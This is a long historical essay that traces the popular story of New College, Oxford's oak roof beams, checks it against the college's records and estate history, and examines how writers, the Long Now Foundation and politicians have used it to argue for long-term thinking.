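# The Oak Beams of New College, Oxford: The Story, the Record and the Lesson about Long-Term Stewardship

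## The story, its tellers and its changing details

According to a popular story, the founders of New College, Oxford, planted a grove of oaks in the 14th century so that their successors would have timber for the dining hall when the original roof beams failed. In the story, the beams failed some 500 years later, and the oaks were ready. The college's archivists say this is a myth. Writers on buildings, ecology and long-term thinking have repeated the story since about 1980, usually as an example of long-term stewardship.

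In the full version of the story, an entomologist climbs into the roof of the hall, pokes a penknife into the great oak beams and finds them full of beetles. The college council is dismayed, because nobody knows where to get oak of that size any more. A junior fellow, one of the younger members of the college's governing body, suggests that there might be oaks on some of the college's extensive land. The council sends for the college forester, who has not been near Oxford for years. He tugs his forelock and replies, "Well sirs, we was wonderin' when you'd be askin'." The founders had planted a grove for this purpose, knowing that oak beams always get beetles in the end. Ever since, each forester had told the next to leave those trees alone, because they were for the college hall.

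Much of the setting is real. An Oxford college is a self-governing body of scholars within the university, with its own buildings, money and land. William of Wykeham, Bishop of Winchester, founded New College in 1379, and its members moved into their new buildings in 1386. Wykeham had learned about construction as clerk of works for much of Windsor Castle. Founders at the time gave their colleges farms, manors and woods, often several counties away, because land produced a steady income. It was therefore not odd for a college to have a forester and woods that most of its fellows never saw.

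The council's worry also makes sense. The timbers are tie beams, which run horizontally from wall to wall and stop the roof from pushing the walls apart. A tie beam has to be as long as the hall is wide and thick enough not to sag, so replacing one requires a tall, straight, old tree.

### From Hawaii to the BBC

Two men did most to spread the story. Gregory Bateson (1904–1980) was an English anthropologist who also worked on language and cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves through feedback. Stewart Brand (born 1938) is the American editor who created the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and ideas that became a handbook of the counterculture. He followed it with a magazine, *CoEvolution Quarterly*, which Clarke's *Gaia in the Systems Countercultures* dates to 1974–84.

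Brand says he first heard the oak story from Bateson in the 1970s, when the two had plenty of opportunity to talk. He admired Bateson greatly. On the cover of Bateson's *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), Brand wrote that he owed the man and the book more understanding than he knew. In Kleiner and Brand's *News That Stayed News*, a 1986 anthology from the magazine, he listed the biologists who had shaped his thinking and put Bateson "last and deepest". According to the same book, Brand introduced Bateson to the governor of California in 1975 and taped the conversation.

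Bateson got the story from a man he does not name. An early text under his name opens by crediting someone who had been "I think a New College student" and who headed the Department of Medicine at the University of Hawaii. Later versions drop this acknowledgement. The location is plausible, since Bateson issued one of his lectures as a contribution from the Oceanic Institute in Hawaii. He also puts "so I am told" before the discovery of the beetles. The story therefore starts as hearsay, at least one remove from Oxford, with no document to support it.

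It is unclear where this early text first appeared. It survives in a 2007 blog post, which doesn't name the original publication but includes an editor's note, "as of 1980", on one of its dates. *Bus Stop Experiment*, a page on a wiki for programmers, says that *CoEvolution Quarterly* printed the story, but doesn't give an issue. The magazine is a plausible place for it, because in the summer of 1979 Brand was thinking about a book on trees and asked readers of *CoEvolution Quarterly* (1979) to send in "Tree Stories", which he offered to pay for. However, the oak story is not named in the contents list of the winter issue of *CoEvolution Quarterly* (1980) or in that of the 1986 anthology.

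*The Next Whole Earth Catalog* (1980) is another candidate. It has a page on Bateson and others on trees, forests and coppicing (cutting trees back to the stump so that they regrow as poles). Its contents list names topics but not the short texts under them, so the absence of the oaks there proves little. No original printing has turned up, so for now the blog post is the only evidence for the early text.

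The version that most people know appeared in 1994 in Brand's book *How Buildings Learn*. In *The Beams of New College*, a passage on pages 130 and 131, Brand presents the story as one that Bateson "used to tell". The book is about how occupants repair buildings, alter them and put them to new uses after the architects have gone. Three years later the BBC turned it into a six-part television series, in which Brand told the oak story. According to Reason's *Friday A/V Club*, Brand wrote and presented the series.

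The clip then circulated separately from the series. In July 2008 an item on the blog kottke.org, which Nate (2008) reposted, offered the two minutes about the oaks as an appetizer for the full three hours and called them perhaps the meatiest tidbit in the book. It is slightly odd that the book's best-known anecdote is about a plan that ran for five centuries and worked perfectly the first time, since Reason's reviewer praises *How Buildings Learn* for its healthy scepticism toward grand plans and its respect for trial and error.

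### What changed between the two texts

Bateson's early text and Brand's 1994 text share nearly all their wording. Both include the penknife, the junior fellow who sticks his neck out, the forelock and the forester's dialect, and both close with the verdict "That's the way to run a culture." They differ almost entirely in their facts and figures.

| Detail | Bateson's early text | Brand's text of 1994 |
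|---|---|---|
| Foundation of the college | "probably" late 16th century | late 14th century |
| Size of the beams | 18 inches square, 20 feet long | two feet square, 45 feet long |
| Discovery of the beetles | five or ten years ago (as of 1980) | a century ago |
| How long the foresters passed on the order | 400 years | 500 years |
| Bateson's own source | a head of medicine at the University of Hawaii | not mentioned |

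These two versions share so much wording that they count as one text with some of the numbers changed, not as independent accounts of an event. Their agreement therefore doesn't make the details they share more likely to be true.

The early text dates the college's foundation about two centuries too late, and the later text corrects this. In the early text, a grove that the founders planted in the late 16th century and foresters guarded for 400 years would be ready in the late 20th century, when Bateson's entomologist climbs into the roof. In the later text, counting 500 years from the late 14th century gives the late 19th, or "a century ago" for a reader in 1994. Both chronologies are consistent, but correcting only the foundation date would have left a gap of two centuries in the foresters' service.

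The new dates also changed how anyone could check the story. In the early version, the beetles were discovered sometime between 1970 and 1975. In 1980 the junior fellow would have been in early middle age, the forester might still have been at work, and anyone could have written to the college to find them both. In the 1994 version everyone involved is long dead, so the story could be checked only against written records. The new dates are closer to a real event, however, since the college's archivist dates a repair of the hall roof to the 1860s.

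The size given for the beams also grew. A timber 18 inches square and 20 feet long contains 45 cubic feet of wood, while one two feet square and 45 feet long contains 180, four times as much. A larger beam makes the council's dismay more reasonable and a special grove more necessary. A commenter on Muffett's post *The beams in the roof of New College, Oxford* objected that an oak about a hundred years old would yield the smaller beam, so nobody needed to wait 500 years. Another asked how old a tree would have to be for Brand's measurements, and a third replied that 200-year-old oak stands in Germany could supply such a beam. Neither text shows who altered the numbers, or when.

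### The next grove

Brand's own addition to the story is the most useful part of his account for judging whether the story is true. He writes that whenever he told it, someone asked whether the college had planted and protected a new grove for when the present beams fail. Brand forwarded the question to the college's archivist and to its clerk of works, the official in charge of the buildings. He reports that they "had no idea."

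The reply casts doubt on the custom that the story describes. If foresters had passed down an instruction about the hall's oaks since the Middle Ages, the obvious time to plant a new grove was when those oaks were felled, yet the two people best placed to know about a new grove had heard of none. The reply does not disprove the story, because the college could have guarded one grove for centuries and then neglected to plant another. Brand printed the reply without drawing any conclusion from it.

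One web copy of Brand's passage ends with a line in square brackets saying that New College describes the story as "nonsense". The line comes after Brand's narrative ends and nothing connects it with him, so whoever copied the text may well have added it. It is poor evidence that Brand knew in 1994 of any denial by the college.

His colleagues certainly knew of a denial later. The Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that Brand co-founded in 1996, promotes long-term thinking and is building a clock meant to run for 10,000 years. When Rose (2008) posted the BBC clip on the foundation's website, in *The oak beams*, he found it "most amusing" that people at New College now denied the story. He assured readers that Brand had "actually chased it all down and verified it", but did not say how. The only enquiry Brand describes in the book is about future oaks, and the answer he got,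 "no idea", does not verify the story about the old ones.

### Other endings

The details kept changing outside Brand's book. *Planning Six Centuries Ahead* (MacDonald, 2004), published in the Canadian online magazine *The Tyee*, told the story as a lesson in sustainable building. MacDonald built wooden boats, and his version adds woodworking details. The entomologist becomes a student searching the roof for a particular scarf joint (a way of joining two timbers end to end), and the pest is the powder-post beetle, which can reduce a beam to powder before anyone notices.

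He gives the beams the early text's measurements, 18 inches and 20 feet, but has the college receive its charter in 1379 and the foresters protect the oaks for 600 years. That is the right interval if the foundation date is correct and the beetles were found recently. The line under the headline gives another date, 1367, twelve years before the college existed.

MacDonald also answers the question that Brand's listeners kept asking. In his telling, the college fells the oaks, replaces the beams and sows the field with acorns from the felled trees, so that the beams can be replaced again in a few hundred years. He gives no source for this ending, which is more satisfying but hard to reconcile with what the archivist and the clerk of works told Brand. An editor's note above the article warns that the story is "more fable than fact, according to New College's own web site", but the article itself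 is left unchanged.

The version on the programmers' wiki leaves out the council and its junior fellow. Instead, a caretaker goes out to the groundskeepers, who greet him with "You must be from New College, we have been expecting you", and the hall's architect is credited with the planting. The hall is from the 14th century and the wait is 400 years, which would put the repair in the 18th century, but by this stage nobody is using the numbers to work anything out, so they no longer have to agree.

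The most cynical variant keeps the founders' foresight but changes what the college does with the oaks. Muffett, who had heard the story from three people with different endings, quotes this version from the website *Boing Boing*, where it appeared in December 2001. The beams have rotted, and the forester reveals the oaks that the dons, the college's senior members, planted 500 years before. The modern dons thank him, chop down the trees and sell the forest, leaving nothing for the next roof.

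## What the records show about the roof and the woods

The dining hall of New College has had three roofs. Carpenters put up the first in the 1380s, the second in 1786 and the third in the 1860s. The story includes only two, and many of its problems come from that omission.

### Three roofs

The medieval hall had a flat tie-beam roof, according to the Victoria County History's *New College* (1954), which draws on the college's own archives. A low louver in the middle of the roof let out smoke from the open hearth below. Nobody knows where the timber for the first beams came from, because no building accounts survive for this part of the college. About a decade later, the builders got the timber for the bell tower and cloister from Windsor Forest.

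The first roof lasted 400 years. In 1786 the college demolished it, and James Pears built a new one above a plaster ceiling for £578 7s. 9d. In *New College* (1901), Rashdall and Rait credit the ceiling to James Wyatt, a much better-known architect. In the second half of Goodall's *Country Life* article *New College, Oxford*, the architectural historian Geoffrey Tyack describes Pears as Wyatt's assistant in Oxford, so Wyatt may have supplied the design and Pears the labour.

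George Gilbert Scott, a Gothic Revival architect, then replaced this roof with an imitation of the medieval one, finishing in 1865. Scott's roof has tie beams again, and a glazed lantern where the louver used to be. The whole restoration, which included the panelling and the windows, cost £5,830 9s. 4d., of which the Junior Common Room, the undergraduates' society, gave £1,000. RCHME's *New College* (1939), part of a royal commission's inventory of historic buildings in Oxford, also dates the roof's renewal to 1786 and its replacement to 1865.

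The width of the hall lets us check the beam lengths given in the story. Rashdall and Rait put the width at 33 feet, and RCHME puts it at 40. The 20-foot timbers in Bateson's early text would have been too short to span either width. Brand's 45-foot beams would be too long for a 33-foot hall but about right for a 40-foot one, allowing a couple of feet at each end to rest on the wall.

The hall's roof is sometimes confused with that of the chapel, which stands end to end with the hall. Scott re-roofed the chapel too, in 1877–81, using hammerbeams, short timbers that project from the walls and leave the middle of the span open. The Victoria County History calls the decision a "lamentable error of judgement". A caption by Historic England, the public heritage body, gives the hall a hammerbeam roof of 1877–81, but that describes the chapel's roof.

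### What Scott found above the ceiling

The same caption adds that Scott used pieces of the original roof, found when workmen took down an 18th-century plaster ceiling. Tyack gives a similar account in Goodall's article, saying that Scott discovered the medieval timbers had decayed when he removed the hall's ceiling. If the founders' beams were still in place in the 1860s, the story is right that they lasted nearly five centuries and then failed.

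The other histories disagree with Tyack. The Victoria County History dates the demolition of the medieval roof to 1786, and Rashdall and Rait date it to about the same time. The caption is weak support for Tyack because its writer mixed up the two rooms. The chapel also had an 18th-century plaster vault, so the old pieces may have come from there.

Tyack's own statement is harder to dismiss, because Pears may have kept some of the old timbers. Reusing them could help explain his lower price. Wyatt's new roof and vault for the chapel, begun three years later, cost £2,734 17s. 6d., nearly five times as much. But a flat ceiling is cheaper than a Gothic vault anyway, so the comparison is only weak evidence of reuse. The roof Scott took down most likely dated mainly from 1786, perhaps with some medieval wood left in it.

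It is also uncertain what wood Pears used. Atlas Obscura's *Oak Beams, New College Oxford* says that he used pitch pine, a resinous North American softwood, because large oak was "apparently unavailable". A snippet from another blog, among the comments on Muffett's post, also dates the pitch pine to the 18th century. Neither gives a source. The Victoria County History gives Pears's name, his price and the plaster ceiling, but not the kind of wood, and neither Rashdall and Rait nor RCHME mentions pine in the hall. The pitch pine remains unconfirmed, though an entry in the college's consolidated accounts, which run from 1767 onwards, might settle the matter.

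The college could have been short of big oak when Pears needed it in 1786 and well supplied when Scott needed it in the early 1860s. An oak that was 150 years old in Scott's time would have been about 75 in 1786, which is young for a large beam.

### The oaks of 1862

The fullest account of Scott's timber comes from a college archivist, whose statement Muffett copied from a page no longer on the college's website. In 1859 the Junior Common Room told the Senior Common Room, the fellows' equivalent, that the hall roof needed repair. In 1862 the senior fellow went on progress, the yearly tour to inspect the college's estates. To make the new beams, he had the largest oaks cut down in woods at Akeley and Great Horwood, Buckinghamshire, which the college had owned since 1441. The archivist adds that nobody had kept these oaks to replace the roof.

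Planning had begun before the undergraduates complained. According to *New College Hall, Oxford*, a page on a website about Scott's buildings, he submitted his plans in 1858 and worked on the hall from 1862 to 1865, with Franklin of Deddington as contractor. None of these accounts mentions a beetle, an entomologist or a forester who told the college about oaks kept for the roof.

Rashdall and Rait confirm that Scott built the roof entirely from timber felled on the college's estates. Both were fellows of the college, writing less than forty years after the event. They had help from James Sewell, and felt "almost entitled to claim him as a joint-author". Sewell had by then been warden (head of the college) for 41 years, so he was in charge when the oaks were felled. If the founders had set those trees aside for this roof, he ought to have known, and a college history would probably have included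 it. Their passage on the hall doesn't mention it. This doesn't prove that there was no reserve, but few people were better placed to have heard of one.

Woodward's *The Annual Progress of New College* contains the notes that Michael Woodward, warden from 1658 to 1675, made on his visits to Great Horwood. He marked trees for felling, priced them, gave some to tenants for repairs and pursued people who stole them. In May 1661 he recorded that the young men of the village had cut down two trees, one of them about two feet square at the bottom and 21 feet long. It split as it fell, and he remarked that stolen goods "doe not thrive". His notes show that Great Horwood had timber as thick as Brand's beams in the 17th century, and that the college could not always prevent its theft.

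Most of the felling was legitimate and done for money. Rickard (1949), in *The Progress Notes of Warden Woodward Round the Oxfordshire Estates*, ranks timber sales second only to rents and tenants' entry payments as a source of income for a landlord. In 1672 the valuation at Great Horwood included 179 oaks at a shilling a foot. Woodward's predecessor, George Marshall, had been less careful. By one estimate the college lost 5,000 trees in his time, mainly at Stanton St John in Oxfordshire. Woodward checked that tenants who felled trees had planted new ones. He also complained that the poor of Great Horwood knocked down unripe acorns for their pigs, leaving none to seed the ground.

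Those acorns may have more to do with Scott's roof than anything the founders did. Nobody has published the ages of the oaks felled in 1862, but the archivist says that an oak needs at least 150 years to yield large timber. Oaks that were 150 to 200 years old in 1862 would have started growing between 1662 and 1712, and Woodward was warden at the start of that period.

### How coppice with standards works

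The archivist says the big oaks came from the ordinary way of managing an English wood, usually called coppice with standards. Two crops share the same ground, and one takes several times as long to grow as the other. The editor of Woodward's notes says the college's woods were largely managed this way.

The quick crop is hazel and ash. Woodmen cut it nearly to the ground every 20 to 25 years and leave the stumps, or stools, alive in the soil. New shoots grow from each stool into poles for the next cut. The warden objected when people dug up stumps because the old stools could then not regrow.

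Oak is the slow crop. Each time the woodmen cut the hazel and ash, they leave scattered oaks, called standards, to grow on. The cutting also lets in light, so young oaks can get established before the hazel and ash grow back and shade them again.

The smaller trees then improve the larger ones by shading them. A commenter on Muffett's post, describing oak woods in Germany, explains that the shade kills an oak's lower branches and forces the crown upwards, which produces a long, straight trunk. An oak without such neighbours spreads sideways and stays short, with massive branches. Shipbuilders can use it for curved parts, but it yields no long beams.

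A standard lives through six or seven cuts of the coppice before it is 150 years old. The owner can then fell it and leave younger oaks to take its place. If the owner doesn't fell too many at once, the wood contains oaks of many ages. Someone who needs a beam will probably find a few large, straight trees that look as if they were saved for that purpose. Woodmen did spare them at every cut, but they didn't need to know about a roof in Oxford to do so.

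### Thorp's denial and the claim of verification

Jennifer Thorp, the college's archivist, called the story a "myth" in 2008. According to *Cameron in Tory conference Oxford analogy blunder*, an article in the Oxford student newspaper *Cherwell*, she wrote a paper that year which said the college acquired the Buckinghamshire land in 1441. She rejected the story again in 2013, after David Cameron used it in a speech, and told the *Guardian* that she had hoped "we had done with this particular chestnut".

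Cherwell quotes two arguments from her. The first is that the college had not acquired the Buckinghamshire estates 500 years before it needed the trees. This is correct, since the college did not exist in 1362, 500 years before the 1862 work. The second is that earmarking trees for a particular room "does not make any sense". This is a judgement about how a sensible landowner behaves. It carries some weight because she knows the estate papers, but it isn't evidence of what the college's foresters did. Cherwell also dates the acquisition to 70 years after the hall was built, but it was 55 years counting from 1386, when the fellows moved in.

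The only support for the story is an assurance from Rose, of the Long Now Foundation, that Brand had verified it. No evidence for it appears to have been published since. Atlas Obscura's page, produced with the foundation, casts doubt on the story. It repeats the date of 1441 and acknowledges that there was "probably no single patch of trees assigned to the beams".

Brand may well have verified part of his story, perhaps that the college had repaired its hall with oak from its own woods, which is true. But he claimed much more on television, and New College never disputed the repair in its denials.

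### The story's claims, one at a time

In the story, the founders' own beams fail. This is mostly false, because Pears rebuilt the roof in 1786. Unless he kept more of the medieval timber than the histories suggest, the roof that needed repair in 1859 was under 80 years old. The story also has the founders predict that oak beams always become beetly in the end, which is doubtful even within New College. The Victoria County History reports that the original cloister roof, from about 1400, and the medieval roof of the old law library, from about 1480, both survive intact.

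The founders could not have planted the oaks at Akeley or Great Horwood in the 1380s if the college had no land there until 1441. The editor of Woodward's notes says that the Buckinghamshire estates were gifts from either Wykeham or Thomas Bekynton, a tutor to Henry VI who later became a bishop. If Wykeham gave them, the college could have owned the woods from the start, but he died in 1404, so the date of 1441 points to Bekynton. The founders could have planted oaks on some other estate, but those would not be the oaks used in Scott's roof.

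Whether the college ever reserved trees for the hall is harder to settle. The date of 1441 doesn't rule it out, since a warden could have set aside oaks at Great Horwood later. The archivist's denial rests on normal forestry practice, which shows that the college didn't need a reserve to get large beams, but it could still have made one.

The events of 1786 are better evidence. The hall needed a new roof that year, and the founders had supposedly planted oaks for that purpose. If a reserve existed and Pears used it, the trees felled in 1862 were different trees. If he didn't use it, perhaps because he bought pine, the plan failed the first time anyone needed it. The story could hold only if the college set the oaks aside after 1786 for the next roof, and then the foresters had guarded them for at most 76 years.

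No known document records the order that the foresters supposedly handed down. Rickard's introduction to the warden's notes covers the warden's timber dealings at length, from ship timber to maypoles, but doesn't mention trees kept for the hall. The council scene is also implausible. It depends on a governing body that doesn't know whether it owns any oak, whereas Rashdall and Rait describe a yearly progress on which the warden and a fellow chose the trees to fell.

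Rashdall and Rait also record a joke that closely resembles the forester's speech. An American visitor tips a New College porter to learn how the grass in the quadrangle is kept so smooth, and the porter replies, "we mows it and we rolls it for 500 years". Rashdall and Rait point out that the college laid the grass in about 1789. There is no proof that the oak story grew out of this joke. But by 1901 people were already telling a story about New College in which a servant with a country accent tells an educated outsider that the secret is five centuries of patience, and, like the oak story, it had the dates wrong.

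The records support one of the story's claims, that the oak came from the college's own land. The archivist names the woods and the year, and Rashdall and Rait had said the same of the whole roof a century earlier, long before Bateson told his story. When the hall needed long oak beams in 1862, the senior fellow inspected the college's woods and found trees big enough.

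## How the story has been used to argue for long-term thinking

People usually tell the oak story to persuade others to think further ahead, and each teller keeps the parts that support that argument.

Brand's version, like Bateson's, ends with "That's the way to run a culture", and its hero is the forester. The founders' idea would be useless five centuries later if everyone had forgotten it, as the college council has, and Brand admires the foresters for remembering the obligation on the council's behalf. *On Oak Beams & Contingency Plans*, a Quiet Babylon blog post that compares several tellings, reads the last line as a reproach to us for no longer running our own culture this way.

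### Hillis and the 10,000-year clock

Danny Hillis, an American inventor who designed supercomputers, heard the story from Brand and used it to introduce his plan for the 10,000-year clock. In *The Millennium Clock*, an essay for the technology magazine *Wired*, Hillis (1995) complained that the future had been shrinking by one year per year for his whole life. When he was a child, people talked about the year 2000, and three decades later they still weren't thinking beyond it.

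Hillis tells the oak story in three sentences. The builder of the hall plants oaks in 1386, expecting the beams to need replacing in a few hundred years, and 19th-century carpenters use the trees to replace them. This version leaves out the beetles, the council and the forester, so nobody in it has to remember anything for 500 years. Hillis admires the planting, then asks whether the carpenters planted new trees for the next replacement, a question that Quiet Babylon calls "even more accusatory" than Brand's ending.

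Hillis doesn't answer the question. He goes straight on to say he wants to build a clock that ticks once a year, which takes the place of the missing grove, and he ends the essay by planting acorns for oaks he will never live to harvest. He had used the oaks in the same way at a dinner with Jonas Salk, who developed a polio vaccine. When Salk asked what problem the clock was supposed to solve, Hillis talked about the shrinking future and the trees.

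Accounts differ on how much the clock owes to the story. Krieger (2002), in *Telling Time Piece*, an article for the *San Jose Mercury News*, reported that Hillis got his inspiration from the beams. NPR's *10,000 Year Clock Challenges Approach To Time* (2013) made the stronger claim that the project "began simply" when Hillis heard the story. Murray (2014) copied out that part of the broadcast in *NPR*, a message to a mailing list for clock enthusiasts. By then Hillis was setting the repair in the common room, "sometime this century", with 40-foot beams. The segment aired on 31 December 2013, about three months after the college's archivist had dismissed the story in the *Guardian*.

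Hillis gave a fuller account in October 2016, in Web of Stories' *The Clock of the Long Now*, this time adding that the story "may be apocryphal". By the time Brand told it to him, he had already noticed that nobody thought past 2000. The story struck him because his own work was about speed. He was worrying about how to get from nanoseconds to femtoseconds, which are a million times shorter, while the people in the story thought in centuries. He began to wonder what the opposite of his work would be, and came up with a very slow clock.

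The oaks are less prominent in other accounts of the clock's origin. In the interview that Axel and Hillis published on the art website e-flux, Hillis began with the idea that the future was shrinking, and dated his first thoughts about the clock to the late 1980s or early 1990s. Brand gave the physicist Sean Carroll the same explanation on a podcast in January 2026 and did not mention the beams. The story probably helped Hillis reach an idea he was already close to having.

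It certainly helped to publicise the idea. According to the Long Now Foundation's *The 10,000 Year Clock*, Hillis first proposed the clock in an email to friends and followed it with the essay. Brand, who had supplied the anecdote, then led the group that set up the foundation, and was now running the organisation that stood to gain from it. Journalists who wrote about the clock passed the anecdote on. Burne's (1999) *Financial Times* article, *Keeping time with the rhythm of the millennia*, opened with the planting of 1386 as a fact and called such an attitude "unthinkable today", when planning five years ahead counts as long-term.

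Smith (2000), in *Software Development Magazine*, attributed the same account to Hillis. The first sentence of Smith's quotation matches Burne's opening word for word, so the two articles are probably not independent. Alexander Rose of the Long Now Foundation was still telling the story in *Time Beyond The Clock* (2020), an episode of the American public radio show To the Best of Our Knowledge that aired again at each of the next three New Years.

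The clock now stands inside a mountain in West Texas, where it first synchronised with the noon sun on the summer solstice of 2025. The Long Now Foundation still quotes the line about acorns on its page about the clock, but no longer tells the story of the beams that explained it.

### A party conference and a finance conference

David Cameron, then the British prime minister, used the oaks to defend his government's programme in his speech to the Conservative Party conference in Manchester on 2 October 2013. He told the story near the end, straight after the words "Think long-term", according to the text in New Statesman's *David Cameron’s speech, Conservative Party Conference 2013* (2013). He didn't name the college, mentioning only a great hall in Oxford near his constituency. He emphasised the long wait for the trees, saying that Columbus reached America and scientists discovered gravity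 before the oaks were ready 500 years later.

Cameron then quoted Margaret Thatcher as saying that politicians should plant trees for their children and grandchildren, and added, "That is what we are doing today." Earlier in the speech he had called for a new high-speed railway and for a budget surplus, so that the country could "fix the roof when the sun is shining". The next election was a year and a half away, and a story about people who plant trees and wait was useful to a government that wanted voters to be patient about spending cuts.

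Michael Mainelli, a financier who later became Lord Mayor of London, referred to the story on 1 February 2010 at a conference on "long finance" at Gresham College in London. Goddard (2010) discussed it the following month in *'Maintenance Planning Over Millennia' or 'How To Cash In A Forest'*. Unlike most people who have used the story, Goddard had looked into it first. He allowed for "an element of poetic licence", gave the main corrections, and then turned to his main question of how an institution should pay for a repair that falls due about every five centuries.

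Goddard's main example was the Church of the Nativity in Bethlehem, which he dated to 565 and which had depended on gifts from rich monarchs. For the repair of 1480, Edward IV of England sent lead, his sister the Duchess of Burgundy provided oak beams, and Venice supplied the craftsmen. English parish churches, by contrast, have an inspection every five years, which lets them plan and save for the next few decades.

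Goddard thought this suggested that ideals last longer than trust funds, but he was less sure that ideals would fund the next roof. By 2010 many of the timbers were rotting, and the three religious communities that shared the building had little spare money and often quarrelled.

### Illustration and evidence

A speaker can use the oak story as an illustration or as evidence. An illustration only has to make an idea vivid, so the story can serve as one even if it is fictional, like the fable of the tortoise and the hare. The story has to be true if it is offered as evidence, because the speaker is then claiming that a real institution kept a plan going for 500 years and that the plan worked, so other institutions could do the same. A quick way to tell which use a speaker is making of the story is to put "once upon a time" in front of it and see whether the argument still works.

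Most defenders of the story treat it as an illustration. Atlas Obscura grants that it is "perhaps apocryphal" but says the lesson in long-term thinking is not. After Cameron's speech, an Oxford student told Cherwell that myths "needn't be true to convey a compelling message". In a 2025 discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one commenter cared less about this case than about "the pattern", and was sure that people have planted trees for use a century or two later. Another thought the archivist was quibbling, because the college had kept up a supply of timber for 400 years.

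Hillis's essay is also consistent with this defence. The magician Teller had advised him to make a convincing documentary about building and hiding the clock, instead of actually building it. Hillis thought Teller was right in a way, because the only clocks that had lasted very long had done so in books, drawings and stories. One of his two examples, the giant hourglass of Uqbar, seems to be a joke, because Uqbar is an imaginary country in a story by Jorge Luis Borges.

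The story's defenders are right that a fable can teach something, and the college did repair its hall with its own oak. But some of them have changed the lesson as well as the facts. Brand praised foresters for keeping a promise, but a college with plenty of big oaks doesn't need anyone to keep a promise. The commenter's appeal to the pattern still depends on the historical claim that some other planting went as planned.

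Another Hacker News commenter replied that people approach a message very differently when they know whether it describes a real event or a tall tale. This matters most when the listener has a decision to make. Suppose a charity wants money to look after something for 500 years, and a donor asks whether anyone has ever done that. If the charity cites New College and the donor gives money as a result, a false precedent has persuaded the donor, even if the cause is good.

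The game designer Adrian Hon raised a different objection on the social network Mastodon in 2024. He wrote that people use the story as evidence that Oxford does things better than other institutions and so deserves support and respect. He had just been in an argument on the forum MetaFilter, in the comments under *How King's College Added 438 Solar Panels to a 500-Year-Old Chapel* (2024), posted by the user chariot pulled by cassowaries. A commenter there had quoted Bateson's early text and said that *The Next Whole Earth Catalog* reprinted it, which is the best lead so far to an early printing.

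Hon pointed out that the story was untrue. One user dismissed this as "i-dotting about the details", because institutions "used to play a long game". The person who had quoted Bateson then posted a statement by Matt Dubuque, who called Bateson his mentor and vouched for the story because the Bateson family was distinguished in science. Dubuque thought that Bateson's father, the geneticist William Bateson, had probably heard it from colleagues at Oxford who studied insects. This is impossible if the early text is correct, because it places the discovery of the beetles in the 1970s and William Bateson died in 1926. People who wanted only a fable would have had no reason to defend the story's accuracy.

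### Which arguments need the story to be true

The correction weakens Burne's article most, because without the planting of 1386 he has no evidence that medieval builders looked further ahead than people do now. The MetaFilter user's claim about institutions also loses its example. Hillis's question about the carpenters depends on the planting too, because without it they had no favour to return.

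One commenter on Hacker News drew a lesson for employers from the story, that knowledge like the foresters' survives only where an organisation keeps its staff for a long time, listens to them and gives them time to write things down. This is sensible advice, but the story is not evidence for it, because the chain of foresters it describes never existed.

Brand's verdict works as an ideal even if no one has lived up to it, but it is more persuasive if a culture has actually been run that way. The Long Now Foundation seems to have wanted the story to serve as both an ideal and a real example. It considers storytelling and myth essential to anything meant to last, yet Rose kept vouching for the story as fact after the college had denied it.

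The clock doesn't depend on the story, because its designers assume that people will forget. An early prototype went to the Science Museum in London, where, Krieger reported, it often stopped because busy staff forgot to wind it. Rose told her that the real issue was "not engineering but human". The clock in Texas gets enough power from the sun to keep its pendulum going without human help for 500 years, the same length of time that Brand's foresters are supposed to have remembered their orders.

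Cameron didn't need the story to be true either. He introduced it as "an old story that's told", and whether his government was planning for the future depended on its policies. But he went on to tell it as fact, which weakened its effect somewhat. *Cherwell* ran a headline about his "analogy blunder" that didn't mention his point about planning.

Goddard's argument about money doesn't need the oaks, because he can use the repairs at Bethlehem instead. His remark about long-term planning depends on them more. He believed that English governments had encouraged people to plant yews for bows and oaks for ships, and that in both cases the technology changed long before the trees were ready. He wrote that planning that far ahead would "have been vindicated" only with roof beams. If nobody planted oaks for the hall, he has no example of such planning succeeding.

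Other plantings have turned out much the same. A Danish commenter on Hacker News wrote that the king of Denmark had oaks planted after the British defeated his navy in 1801 and 1807, so that later generations could build battleships. The trees matured in the 1960s. The commenter concluded that you can't plan 150 years ahead. On Mastodon, someone told Hon about the oak forest at Visingsö in Sweden, where technology also changed before anyone needed the timber. Hon read about it and called it "a far more useful lesson".

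## Earmarked trees or a general stock: testing the lesson

The owners of a hall have two ways to make sure they can replace its oak beams in a few centuries. They can plant an earmarked grove, trees kept for one named future use, as the founders do in the story. Or they can keep a general stock of mature timber, with no use fixed in advance, and take what they need when the roof fails. New College got its oak in 1862 from a general stock, although people who repeat the story admire the earmarked grove.

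An earmarked grove works only if five things go right:

1. Someone foresees the need.
2. Someone plants early enough.
3. Every caretaker passes the instruction on to the next.
4. Nobody sells the trees or uses them for something else.
5. People still need the same kind of timber when the trees are mature.

### Foresight, planting and memory

The planters don't have to know when the roof will fail. An oak yields large timber from about 150 years old and may still be sound at 600, so one grove could supply beams for a roof that fails at any time over several centuries. It can't easily supply two roofs that fail within a short time of each other, as New College's did, because the replacement trees would still be too young.

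Even people working under a roof can misjudge its condition. Richard II commissioned the oak roof of Westminster Hall, in London, in 1393. According to Hansard (1914), the official record of parliamentary debates, Sir John Taylor reported in 1896 that the roof was in fair condition. When inspectors put up scaffolding after 1912, they found that beetle larvae had hollowed out many of the main joints to a shell. In April 1914 the government's spokesman, Benn, told the Commons that for many years two former sailors had climbed ladders to inspect the roof and give their view of it (Hansard, 1914). An oil bomb caused the next damage in the Second World War, and nobody in 1393 could have known to plant trees for that repair.

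Planting early enough is difficult because the planter does the work and gets nothing for it. *Skibets krav til skoven*, Nielsen's history of ship timber in Denmark, describes two attempts to solve this. In 1710 the king offered young men 8 skillings, payable when they married, for every tree they had raised. Nielsen knew of no plantation that resulted. In Schleswig and Holstein, a law of 1737 required men in the forest villages to plant ten oaks or fifteen beeches before they married, with a fine for every missing tree. Several plantations made under this law were still standing when Nielsen wrote, in about 1960.

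An instruction can last for at least 140 years. In 1831 Sweden began planting oaks for its navy on Visingsö, an island in Lake Vättern. According to the Swedish Armed Forces' *The Navy celebrates its 500th anniversary*, the military was told in 1975 that the oaks were ready for delivery. This is the nearest real equivalent to the forester's speech in the Oxford story, but it took only 144 years and the foresters had written records. *Nära målgång efter 125 år* (2019), a newsletter from the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, describes careful records of the planting and numbered trees, some of which researchers have measured regularly for nearly 125 years.

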